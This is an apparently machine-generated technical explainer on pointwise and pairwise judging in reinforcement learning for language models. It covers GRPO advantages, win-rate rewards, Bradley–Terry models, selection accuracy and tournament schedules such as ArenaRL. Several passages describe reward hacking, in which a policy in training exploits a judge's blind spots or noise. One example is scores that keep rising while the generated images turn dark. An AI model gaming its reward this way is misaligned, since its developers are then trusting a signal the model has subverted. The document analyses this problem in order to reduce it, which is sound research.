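# Pointwise and pairwise judging in reinforcement learning for language models, and its effect on test-time scaling

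## Scores, comparisons and the gap between one attempt and many

Pointwise and pairwise judging are two ways of evaluating a language model's answers. A pointwise judge scores each answer without seeing any others. A pairwise judge sees two answers to the same question and either picks the better one or scores both. The judge can be a person, but in work on mathematics and programming it is usually a second language model or the model that wrote the answers.

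Developers need such verdicts during reinforcement learning and again after training. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. After training, a developer may let the model answer a question many times and keep one answer. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means using extra computation while the model is in use.

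### One exercise, sixteen programs

A programming exercise in the appendix to *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what each judge has to do. The program receives a string of letters and a number k, and must decide whether the string contains a run of exactly k identical letters, with a different letter or the end of the string on either side. For "aabbb" and k = 2, the answer is yes, because of "aa". Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote sixteen programs, and fourteen were right. One of the two wrong programs had an off-by-one error. It checked the last letter of the run instead of the letter after it, so it always found a match.

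The same model then acted as judge. The pointwise prompt contains the exercise and one program, and instructs the model to act as an expert code reviewer, trace the program on test cases, and rate it with a whole number from 1 (incorrect) to 10 (correct and robust). The pairwise prompt has nearly the same text but contains two programs, A and B, and requires a rating for each. The program with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie. Both formats therefore use the same scale and differ only in whether the judge sees one program or two when it assigns a rating.

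The pointwise judge gave fifteen of the sixteen programs a 10, including the off-by-one program, which won the tie because it was first in the list. The pairwise judge, after a series of comparisons, put both wrong programs at the bottom. Singh and colleagues also print an exercise with the opposite result, in which only one of the sixteen programs was right. The pointwise judge gave all sixteen a 10 and the tie-break happened to pick the right one, while the pairwise judge ranked that program last. Their explanation is that when all the programs look alike, a head-to-head comparison can turn small differences of style into a ranking.

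The policy is the model that writes the answers, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A candidate is one complete answer sampled from the policy. The candidates for one prompt form a pool, or, during training, a group.

### From a verdict to a training signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the training algorithm in which the choice of judge shows most plainly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G candidates, and candidate i earns a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

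$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the candidate's tokens (word fragments) more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

Suppose the sixteen programs were such a group, and the reward were 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other, the right-or-wrong version given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each of the fourteen right programs gets an advantage of +0.38 and each wrong one gets −2.65. If the pointwise judge's ratings replace the tests, fifteen programs have a 10 and one has a 6. The mean is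 then 9.75, the fifteen get +0.26 each, and the program rated 6 gets −3.87. The off-by-one program is among the fifteen, so training would push the policy towards its bug as strongly as towards a correct solution.

GRPO therefore compares candidates even when the judge scores each one separately. Subtracting the group's mean reward makes every reward relative to the group, so a group whose rewards are all equal provides no training signal. A pairwise judge changes the earlier step that produces rᵢ. One way to turn its verdicts into a number is the win-rate reward, which is the share of the other candidates in the group that a candidate beats.

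*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for prompts on which nearly all candidates succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation for those prompts is small. Singh and colleagues leave out the division and use the reward minus the group mean, so papers that all report "GRPO" can differ in this detail. The effect of the division also depends on the judge, because a judge that spreads its ratings widely gives a larger standard deviation for the same candidates than one that bunches them.

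A problem with an answer key does not need a judging model. A script can compare the final number with the known one, or run unit tests, which are short checks that feed a program inputs and inspect its outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), credits such automatic checks with clear, objective verdicts. However, they only work on problems with accessible answers, and many give a single verdict at the end of a long solution without showing where it went wrong. A learned judge works on problems without a key and can comment on single steps. It also makes mistakes, especially on problems unlike those in its training data, and a policy in training can learn to exploit those mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

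A verifier is a model that judges whether candidates are correct. When the policy judges its own candidates, this is called self-verification. Even a policy trained entirely on unit tests may need a verifier after training, because new problems from users seldom come with hidden tests.

### One attempt and many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled candidate is correct. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N is. If each candidate for some problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

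$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

and a problem that the policy solves one time in ten has a pass@16 of about 81%. Benchmarks report the average over many problems, and the average hides a good deal. Take a policy that always solves half the problems and never the other half: its pass@1 is 50%, and so is its pass@5. A policy that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97%. The distance between the two numbers measures how much of the benchmark lies in the region where the policy sometimes succeeds.

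The gap between one attempt and many is still wide for the strongest models. On Terminal-Bench 4, where a model has to complete realistic tasks at a computer's command line, GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 points from pass@1 to pass@5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gains 20.9, according to leaderboard figures quoted in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark still leaves plenty of room for improvement, since the best score in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 67.2%, by Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer who sampled five attempts would get the full gains only if a faultless judge chose among them.

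In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N candidates, has a judge score them and keeps the one with the highest score, but real judges are imperfect. Majority voting needs no judge, since it returns the most frequent final answer. It suits mathematics, where final answers are easy to compare, but fails for programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. It also fails when the policy makes the same mistake more often than it reaches the correct answer. Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from the February 2025 round of HMMT, a student mathematics competition. The problem asks for the smallest value of the product xyz under three equations, which have two solutions, with products 576 and 1/576. Of 128 candidates from the open model GPT-OSS-20B, 45 gave the correct 1/576 and 67 gave 576, so majority voting returns the wrong answer. The faulty reasoning began by assuming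 that all three numbers exceed 1, although the problem only requires them to be positive.

A pointwise judge did no better with that mistake. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model rate one of the wrong candidates twenty times, and it gave a 10 nineteen times. When the judge saw the same candidate in random groups of four, an extension of the pairwise format, it gave that candidate a 1 or a 2 in seventeen of twenty trials. In the group they reproduce, another candidate's final answer was 1/576, and the judge went back to check whether the numbers had to exceed 1. This is one problem, chosen as an illustration, but it suggests that a second answer can help by leading the judge to recheck an assumption it would otherwise have accepted.

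Selection accuracy is how often the candidate finally picked is correct. A procedure that only picks, and writes nothing new, can be right only if the pool holds a correct candidate. This gives an identity:

selection accuracy = pass@N × the chance of picking a correct candidate when the pool holds one

The selection gap is pass@N minus selection accuracy, which is the share of problems on which the policy produced a correct answer but the selection procedure chose a wrong one. Picking at random gives a selection accuracy equal to pass@1, so the baseline for the second factor is pass@1 divided by pass@N. A judge is useful only to the extent that it improves on that baseline.

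As N grows, pass@N rises, but the chance of picking a correct candidate when the pool contains one tends to fall. In a hypothetical case where pass@8 is 80% and that chance is three in four, selection accuracy is 60%. If a larger pool raises pass@N to 90% but lowers the chance to two in three, selection accuracy is still 60%, so the extra candidates don't improve it. Buvanesh and colleagues measured something close to this pattern when they applied the pairwise selection method of Singh and colleagues to GPT-OSS-20B on recent competitive programming problems. As the pool grew from 8 candidates to 128, selection accuracy rose modestly and the selection gap widened from roughly 5 points to 11.

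A reward can raise pass@1 by concentrating the policy on answers it already gives often, but if the policy then loses its rare correct answers to hard problems, pass@N falls at large N. Candidate diversity, the degree to which the policy's candidates for one prompt differ, therefore matters when evaluating a training method. It has several measures (pass@N at large N, the number of distinct solutions, the distance in meaning between candidates), and a policy can improve on one while getting worse on another.

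The verification budget is the compute used to judge candidates, as distinct from the compute used to write them. A compute-matched comparison keeps the total of the two equal across methods, on a stated measure such as calls, tokens, money or time.

### Four places where a comparison can enter

"Pairwise" can describe four different components of a system, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the rest.

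It can describe the loss that trains a reward model, a network that outputs a score for an answer. This is the oldest of the uses. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which they preferred, since in some domains people found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores. They fitted a reward function to the choices and trained the policy on the number it produced. Reward models for language usually learn from a loss of the same family, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

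$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(\text{preferred}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Here R is the model's score, and σ is a function that converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The model is trained on comparisons, but once trained it scores one answer at a time, so it is a pointwise judge by the definition above.

A comparison can also set the policy's reward. During training, the judge compares two candidates from the same group, and its verdict, perhaps as a win rate, enters the advantage calculation. *SP3O* (2026) describes a similar method, which estimates differences in return from preferences between segments of behaviour and uses those estimates to update the policy without a reward model.

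Third, comparison can be the task a verifier is trained on. Singh and colleagues train one model to write programs and to rate pairs of its own programs, and they reward the ratings for agreeing with the unit tests. Although the method is described as pairwise, the reward for the programs comes only from the tests, not from the pairwise ratings.

Finally, a pairwise judge can select the answer at test time, when the policy no longer changes, as one did with the sixteen programs above.

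Results probably differ between test-time selection and training. Selection needs only the top of the ranking to be right, so a judge can misorder the bottom half of the pool without doing harm, whereas in GRPO every candidate's reward enters the update. A judge with a blind spot makes some wrong picks when the policy is fixed, but a policy in training can learn to fill its groups with candidates that exploit the blind spot. Liu and colleagues find a similar split in the literature on reward models. A reward model's accuracy at telling good answers from bad may not predict how well it does in best-of-N selection or in reinforcement learning. Models that score each step of a solution often beat whole-answer models at test-time selection, but their advantage in training is less clear because noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

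## What the mathematics says about replacing a score with a comparison

With a tie counted as half a win, the win-rate reward of candidate i in a group of G is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

Here cᵢⱼ is 1 if candidate i beats candidate j, 0 if it loses and ½ if the two tie. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used a reward of this kind to train an image generator, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used one to train language models. Their formulas have no ½, because their judges must always name a winner. Each comparison shares out one point between two candidates, so the win rates in a group average ½. (Liu, Yu and colleagues give the average as zero, which would hold if a loss counted as −1. The slip changes nothing, since GRPO subtracts the average anyway.)

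### Answers that are simply right or wrong

Suppose that every answer is either right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0), that the judge never errs, and that it declares a tie between two right answers or two wrong ones. The result of a comparison is then cᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢ − rⱼ)/2, which comes to 1, ½ or 0 as it should. Averaging over the other candidates gives

$$w_i = \frac12 + \frac12\big(r_i - \text{mean of the other rewards}\big) = \frac12 + \frac{G}{2(G-1)}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

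where r̄ is the mean reward of the whole group. The second step rests on an identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026): subtracting the mean of the other candidates gives the same result as subtracting the group mean, multiplied by G/(G − 1). The win rate is therefore a linear function of the pointwise reward. Standardising the rewards with GRPO's advantage formula cancels any constant and any positive multiplier. Both formats end up with identical advantages.

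If three of eight candidates are correct and a tie counts as half a win, a correct candidate beats five wrong ones and ties with two correct ones, so its win rate is (5 + 1)/7 = 6/7. A wrong candidate loses to three and ties with four, so its win rate is 2/7. The pointwise rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, and the win rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.277. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both methods give a correct candidate an advantage of +1.29 and a wrong one −0.77. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation, the win-rate advantages are only 4/7 as large as the pointwise ones, but this factor is the same for every prompt, so a higher learning rate would make up the difference.

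A comparison can thus change the training signal only if answers differ in degree, the judge makes mistakes, or it handles ties differently.

A single wrong verdict does less harm in pairwise judging than in pointwise judging. Suppose the pointwise judge mistakes one of the five wrong candidates for a right one. The group now appears to hold four right and four wrong answers, and the misjudged candidate gets an advantage of +1, the same as the correct ones. Now suppose a pairwise judge makes one mistake and prefers that wrong candidate to one of the correct ones. Because the win rate averages seven verdicts, it rises only from 2/7 to 3/7, and the candidate's advantage is still negative, at −0.29. But if the judge takes the wrong candidate for a right one in all seven comparisons, the win rates are those of a group with four correct candidates, and the advantage is +1 again.

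### Answers that differ in degree

Now let four candidates have scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.90, and let a pairwise judge prefer the higher-scoring candidate in every pair.

| Score | Advantage from the score | Win rate | Advantage from the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.82 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.81 | −0.57 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 0.82 | −0.32 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| 0.90 | +1.70 | 1 | +1.34 |

Replacing the scores with win rates means that training encourages the second-best candidate instead of discouraging it. The scores put one candidate far ahead of three similar ones, so training on them moves probability towards the leader and away from the rest. The win rates keep only the order, so the gap of 0.01 at the bottom counts as much as the gap of 0.08 at the top. This discards useful information if the top candidate really is much better, but limits the damage if the judge has overrated some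 quirk of it.

This change does not require a judge to see two candidates together. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) takes scores from an ordinary pointwise reward model, ranks the candidates in each group, and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst. When a pairwise judge always names a winner and its preferences contain no cycles, a candidate's win rate w is its rank rescaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the advantage in *GOPO* equals 4w − 2. The four candidates above would get −2, −0.67, +0.67 and +2, the same pattern as the last column of the table with a larger spread.

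Choi and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the random part of the gradient has a larger expected squared size with their advantages than with GRPO's. The ratio is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) for groups of size G, or 1.71 for groups of eight, and they connect this increase with faster training. But the increase comes from placing the ends of the scale at ±2. Standardised win rates and standardised scores have the same mean square, so ranking alone does not enlarge the update.

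*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) examines groups of two candidates. In a group of this size, pointwise and pairwise judging give the same result whenever the two scores differ. The better candidate gets +1 and the worse gets −1, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.0001.

### What a small standard deviation does to noise

Standardising scores can amplify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus random noise. If the candidates in a group are equally good, their scores differ only by noise, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even a gap of 0.0001 to the size of an ordinary signal. Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage". They show that the gradient contains a factor of one over the standard deviation, and they blame this effect for reward hacking in image generation,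 where similar images get tightly clustered scores. In one of their runs, the scores kept rising while the images turned unnaturally dark.

The division changes only the size of an advantage, but noise can also change its sign, and the appendix to *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses when it does. If the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation τ to every reward, the error remaining after GRPO subtracts the group mean has standard deviation τ√(1 − 1/G). If the four scores in the table were the true values and τ were 0.02, the candidate at 0.82 would fall on the wrong side of the mean about 24% of the time, and the one at 0.80 about 3% of the time.

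Right-or-wrong rewards limit how much dividing by the standard deviation can magnify reward differences within a group. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that a group of up to sixteen with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, so the division enlarges differences in some groups at most about twice as much as in others. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports that the scaling for groups of eight is within a factor of 1.51 of a constant.

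Fractional rewards have no such floor. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* studies language models that recommend items, where one possible reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. If only one candidate in the group earns a reward, it gets the same advantage whether one person in 40 named its item or all 40 did. The paper treats this fortyfold magnification of the smaller reward as a worst case. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, while another, with a different model and a length control, trained normally.

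The simplest remedy is to drop the division and keep the pointwise judge. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, this improved answer quality when a reward model supplied dense, noisy scores, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* compared training with and without the division on simulated control tasks and found average scores within 0.003 of each other, except on one version of a pendulum task. The division hurt performance there because it gave starting positions with hardly any variation in results as much weight as those that offered the most to learn from.

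### Whether comparisons cure the noise

Wang and colleagues propose replacing scores with comparisons. Win rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation is never tiny. They also depend on how the candidates rank instead of on small, unreliable gaps between their scores.

The first half of this is true but does not help. For eight strictly ranked candidates, the standard deviation of the win rates is always 0.33, however much the candidates differ, because turning them into wins and losses has already magnified the differences. If the top score in the table were 0.83 instead of 0.90, the four scores would be evenly spaced, and both formats would give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.8000, 0.8001, 0.8002 and 0.8003 would give the same result. With the original 0.90, the advantages from the scores put the bottom three candidates within 0.50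 of one another, while those from the win rates spread them over 1.79. If the differences among those three are noise, the comparison format magnifies it about three and a half times as much as the scores do.

When all eight candidates are correct, exact pointwise rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the policy. A pairwise judge that must pick a winner each time, and does so consistently, ranks them on some other quality and produces advantages from +1.53 down to −1.53. In the group with three correct candidates, such forced choices change the win rates to 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. The top-ranked wrong candidate wins 4/7 of its comparisons and gets an advantage of +0.22, so training encourages a wrong answer. When most candidates are correct, training discourages some correct answers instead. In the *V1* example, where fourteen of sixteen programs are correct, a flawless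 judge that had to break every tie would leave six correct programs with win rates below ½.

These forced choices are harmless when the only task is to pick one answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves this. Suppose a pool holds B wrong answers and the judge is right about every pair that contains one correct and one wrong answer. Each correct answer beats all B wrong ones, while a wrong answer can beat at most the B − 1 other wrong ones. Every answer with the most wins is therefore correct, however the judge settles the remaining pairs, though those pairs do matter in training.

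If the judge settled equal pairs by tossing a fair coin, the average win rates would be the same as if each tie counted as ½, and the harm would be extra noise. If it settles them by style, the policy learns the style. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides some evidence of how real judges behave. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, fifty times in each format. Their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet on most tasks they chose the same winner nearly every time. On 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth of the judge's verdicts disagreed with its majority verdict. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the answer shown first on 21 of the 29 tasks.

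Yagubyan concludes that forced choices overstate differences in quality, but the study is small, its judges are old models and its pairs were deliberately close. It also had no answer key, so the consistent winners may have been slightly better in ways that a ten-point scale is too coarse to register. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) supports this second explanation. A judge there used only about 20 distinct scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. When a capable judge compared the same pairs directly, it found differences that the scores had missed. Both explanations can be right for different tasks, since two essays with a score of 9 may well differ in quality, while two programs that pass every test are equally correct.

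A pairwise method can also let the judge abstain. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, show the judge each chosen pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, they count a tie and leave both candidates out of the update. This removes verdicts that depend on position, but a judge that consistently prefers one style will still pick the same winner in both orders.

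The remaining argument for comparisons is that they may be more accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that judges rank two similar images more reliably than they score each one. If so, the ranking contains less noise to magnify. We can't determine this from the algebra, because it depends on the judge and the task. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect either, since their pairwise judge was a different model from their pointwise ones.

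### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, whose loss function trains most reward models, links scores to comparisons. Each candidate has a score s, and the probability that candidate i beats candidate j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(s_i - s_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and a 95% chance if the gap is 3. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves them unchanged. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot show whether the answers are all good or all bad, and a reward model trained on them may use a different baseline score for every prompt.

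Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that adding a prompt-specific constant to the reward does not change the best policy under the usual training objective, which combines the reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. GRPO also cancels the constant when it subtracts the group mean. The constant does matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to accept every answer above a fixed threshold.

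Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the probabilities, so the size of a gap is meaningful under this model. Choi and colleagues use ranks because they argue that reward models are in practice better at ordering answers than at measuring the distance between them. However, a judge could keep the distances by reporting a probability instead of a winner. For a small gap d, the formula gives a probability of about ½ + d/4, so the win rate is again approximately linear in the scores. If the four scores in the table were Bradley–Terry scores, win rates averaged from probabilities would bring the advantages back to −0.82, −0.57, −0.32 and +1.70. The second-best candidate's advantage changed sign because the judge rounded each comparison to a win or a loss, not because it compared the candidates.

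### Learning a reward from scores or from differences

A developer with numerical scores must also decide how to fit a reward model to them. Lee and colleagues ask when fitting the differences between scores works better than fitting the scores themselves. Their theory covers learning the reward but not training a policy. No judge sees two answers side by side, since the pairs exist only in the loss function.

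The data consist of n prompts with m answers each, all sampled from a fixed policy, and every answer has a noisy numerical reward. Value regression, the pointwise method, chooses the function f that minimises the average of (f(x,a) − r)², where x is the prompt and a the answer. Value difference regression takes two answers to the same prompt and minimises the average squared error in the difference between their rewards. The central assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

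$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x)$$

The learner's function class contains f\* but need not contain b\*, a nuisance term that depends only on the prompt. This term can arise because some prompts are harder or because a grader is stricter on some topics.

An invented example shows how the nuisance term biases pointwise regression. Suppose length is the only feature. On an easy prompt, answers of 300 and 400 words score 0.9 and 0.8. On a hard prompt, answers of 100 and 200 words score 0.3 and 0.2. Within each prompt, an extra hundred words lowers the score by 0.1. But a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.22 per hundred words, because the longer answers belong to the easier prompt. Regression on differences compares answers only within a prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels and the estimated slope is −0.1 per hundred words.

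Lee and colleagues measure success by the error in the predicted reward after subtracting each prompt's average. This error limits the regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the answer that the learned function ranks first instead of the truly best one. The limit is looser when the sampling policy rarely writes the answers that might rank first. For a finite class of functions 𝓕, and leaving out constant factors in the statistical terms, the bounds on the squared error are

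$$\text{scores:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \Big(\frac{M^2 + MR}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{nm}\Big)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

$$\text{differences:}\quad \Big(\frac{M^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2 + MR}{nm}\Big)\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

Here ε is the smallest average squared error that any function in the class achieves against the true reward, M is the largest value such a function takes, R is the largest possible reward, τ² is the variance of the noise, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

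The first bound contains ε, which more data does not reduce, even if the nuisance term is its only source. Differencing removes the nuisance term. It also divides the term MR by the total number of answers instead of the number of prompts, which helps most when the nuisance term makes rewards much larger than the differences between answers. Both bounds contain M²/n, since more answers to old prompts teach the learner little about new ones. A lower upper bound does not prove a lower error, so the paper also constructs a case where pointwise regression still incurs regret. In that case, the probability that differencing incurs no regret approaches one exponentially fast as the number of prompts grows.

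For linear functions of d features the result is less one-sided. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{scores:}\quad \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon_1 d}{n} + \frac{\varepsilon_2 d}{n^2} + \frac{\tau^2 d}{nm} + \frac{R^2\alpha^2 d}{(nm)^2}$$

$$\text{differences:}\quad \frac{\tau^2 d'}{nm} + \frac{R^2\alpha'^2 d'}{(nm)^2}$$

The terms with ε, ε₁ and ε₂ vanish when the class contains the true reward. The number of feature directions that vary between answers to the same prompt is d′, which is never larger than d. The quantities α and α′ measure how unevenly the data cover the features and the differences in features, respectively, and either can be much larger than the other.

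Differencing adds variance when α′ is large. In one of the paper's examples, the policy produces two kinds of answer, the rarer with probability p. At p = 0.02, only about 4% of pairs contain one of each kind, and only those pairs carry information about which kind is better. In this case α′ is about 5, compared with 1.9 for α. Pointwise regression can still learn from the level of each reward, provided no nuisance term distorts it.

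A synthetic experiment in the same paper varies both effects. It uses 200 prompts with eight sampled answers each, and the sampling policy produces the less common kind of answer 2% of the time. With no nuisance term, pointwise regression had the lower regret, by 0.004. Differencing had the lower regret by 0.001, within the margin of error, when the nuisance term's typical size was a quarter of the signal's, by 0.019 when it was half, and by 0.249 when it was twice. In this design, differencing added little regret when it was unnecessary, while pointwise regression could add much more when a nuisance term was present. This did not hold when the policy never produced the less common kind of answer. Differencing then had no relevant pairs, and its regret was 0.84 higher than that of pointwise regression even without a nuisance term.

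For differencing to work well, the sampled answers must differ in the quality that determines the reward. In a further test, Lee and colleagues kept the answers equally varied and changed only which of their features the reward depended on. Differencing fell behind as the reward came to depend on the feature that rarely varied among answers to the same prompt.

They also trained simple linear scorers on a language model's internal representations of its answers to 1,000 prompts, with rewards from three existing reward models. With 64 or more labelled answers per prompt, differencing had lower regret under all three reward models. At 512 answers, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64 answers, the gain was not consistent. The experiment does not show that a nuisance term was the cause. In a last test, the learned rewards guided a step-by-step search on 100 competition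 mathematics problems, this time with a Bradley–Terry loss for the pairs. The pairwise versions solved 16 and 13 problems and the pointwise versions solved 15 and 10, but these differences are too small to support a conclusion.

This argument for differences does not apply to the win-rate reward. If a pointwise judge scores every response to a prompt too low by the same amount, GRPO removes that error when it subtracts the group mean. The policy update therefore already has the protection that differencing gives to reward learning.

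### The number of judge calls

Scoring a group of G candidates takes G calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 calls, or G(G − 1) if the judge is given each pair in both orders.

| Candidates | Pointwise calls | Pairwise calls, one order | Pairwise calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

A pairwise call is also longer, because the judge reads two candidates. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that, with groups of eight, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware, so they kept their pairwise experiments small. Choi and colleagues used 128 prompts with eight candidates each per training step. Comparing every pair of candidates for each prompt would take 3,584 calls per step, or 7,168 if each pair were judged in both orders. They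 instead rank the candidates by their scores, which takes only 1,024 calls.

Tournament schedules reduce the number of judge calls by skipping most pairs. Cao and colleagues go further by randomly splitting each group into separate pairs. Judging each pair in both orders takes G calls, the same as pointwise scoring, but each candidate's reward then depends on a single opponent. Comparing all pairs of eight candidates in both orders takes 56 calls, enough for a pointwise judge to score each candidate seven times instead. Averaging the seven scores would cut the standard deviation of independent errors by 62%, but it would not reduce an error that the judge makes every time.

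## Training experiments in which the judge's verdict is the policy's reward

Wang and colleagues developed Pref-GRPO, their win-rate method, for image generation, but their argument about noise in tightly clustered scores applies equally to text. A language model's attempt at a long task can fill many pages, so comparing every pair of attempts takes a lot of compute. Later experiments therefore compared each attempt with only a chosen subset of the others. Most of them also changed something besides the judging format, so their headline numbers may not reflect the format alone.

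### A tournament inside each group

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips or write research reports, tasks that have no answer key. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as a map service or web search. A candidate here is the record of a whole attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls and final answer.

The paper measures how noisy a pointwise judge is. For one example query during training, the judge scored every candidate in the group once, then scored each candidate repeatedly. The variation between repeated scores of the same candidate was about as large as the standard deviation of scores across the group. Zhang and colleagues argue that candidates grow more alike as the policy improves, so their scores fall within a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They call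 this discriminative collapse.

This is worse for pointwise scoring than it looks, because the spread from a single round of scoring already includes the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation 80% as large as the observed spread, it accounts for 64% of the variance in the group's scores, leaving 36% for real differences between candidates. If the two are equal, noise accounts for all of the variance. However, the measurement covers only one query and only the pointwise judge, so it shows a problem with scores but doesn't show that comparisons are less noisy.

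The pairwise judge in *ArenaRL* is Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba. It reads the query, two candidates and a rubric, and scores each candidate. It then scores them again with their order swapped, and the candidate with the higher total wins. Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

| Schedule | Who meets whom | Comparisons for 8 candidates | Comparisons for 16 | Win rate after training with groups of 8 |
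|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Every pair | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | Each candidate meets an anchor, then enters a knockout | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | Random draw, out after two defeats | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | Candidates with equal records, for a fixed number of rounds | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Anchor only | Each candidate meets the anchor | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |

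The last column gives the trained policy's win rate on 250 travel queries. This is the share of verdicts, excluding ties, in which two evaluator models preferred the policy's output to a reference from a strong proprietary model. Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 16.4%.

Seeded single elimination works in two stages. The policy first generates one attempt, the anchor, by always picking its most probable next token, and generates the rest of the group by random sampling. The judge compares each of the other attempts with the anchor, which takes N − 1 comparisons for a group of N, and the scores determine the seeding. The second stage is a knockout. In its first round, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on, which keeps strong candidates from eliminating each other early. Each match removes one candidate, so finding a champion takes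 another N − 1 comparisons. The total of 2N − 2 roughly doubles when the group doubles, whereas the round-robin total roughly quadruples.

A candidate's rank depends on the round it reached, and average scores break ties between candidates eliminated in the same round. The ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0, which GRPO standardises.

The differences between the best schedules are too small to rank them. If each of the 250 queries were an independent win or loss, the standard error of a win rate near 32% would be about 3 points. Results also vary by task. Seeded elimination reached 69.9% on searches for nearby places, against 41.3% for the anchor alone, but the anchor alone did better at comparing means of transport, by 30.9% to 22.9%. The table suggests that a schedule with fewer comparisons performs almost as well as a full round-robin.

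### What the gains over pointwise training include

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on example attempts, then trained it further with ArenaRL, GRPO, or GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes its updates over whole sequences. GRPO and GSPO used pointwise scores.

| Training | Travel planning, win rate | Research reports, win rate among valid answers | Research queries with a valid answer | Writing, average score |
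|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

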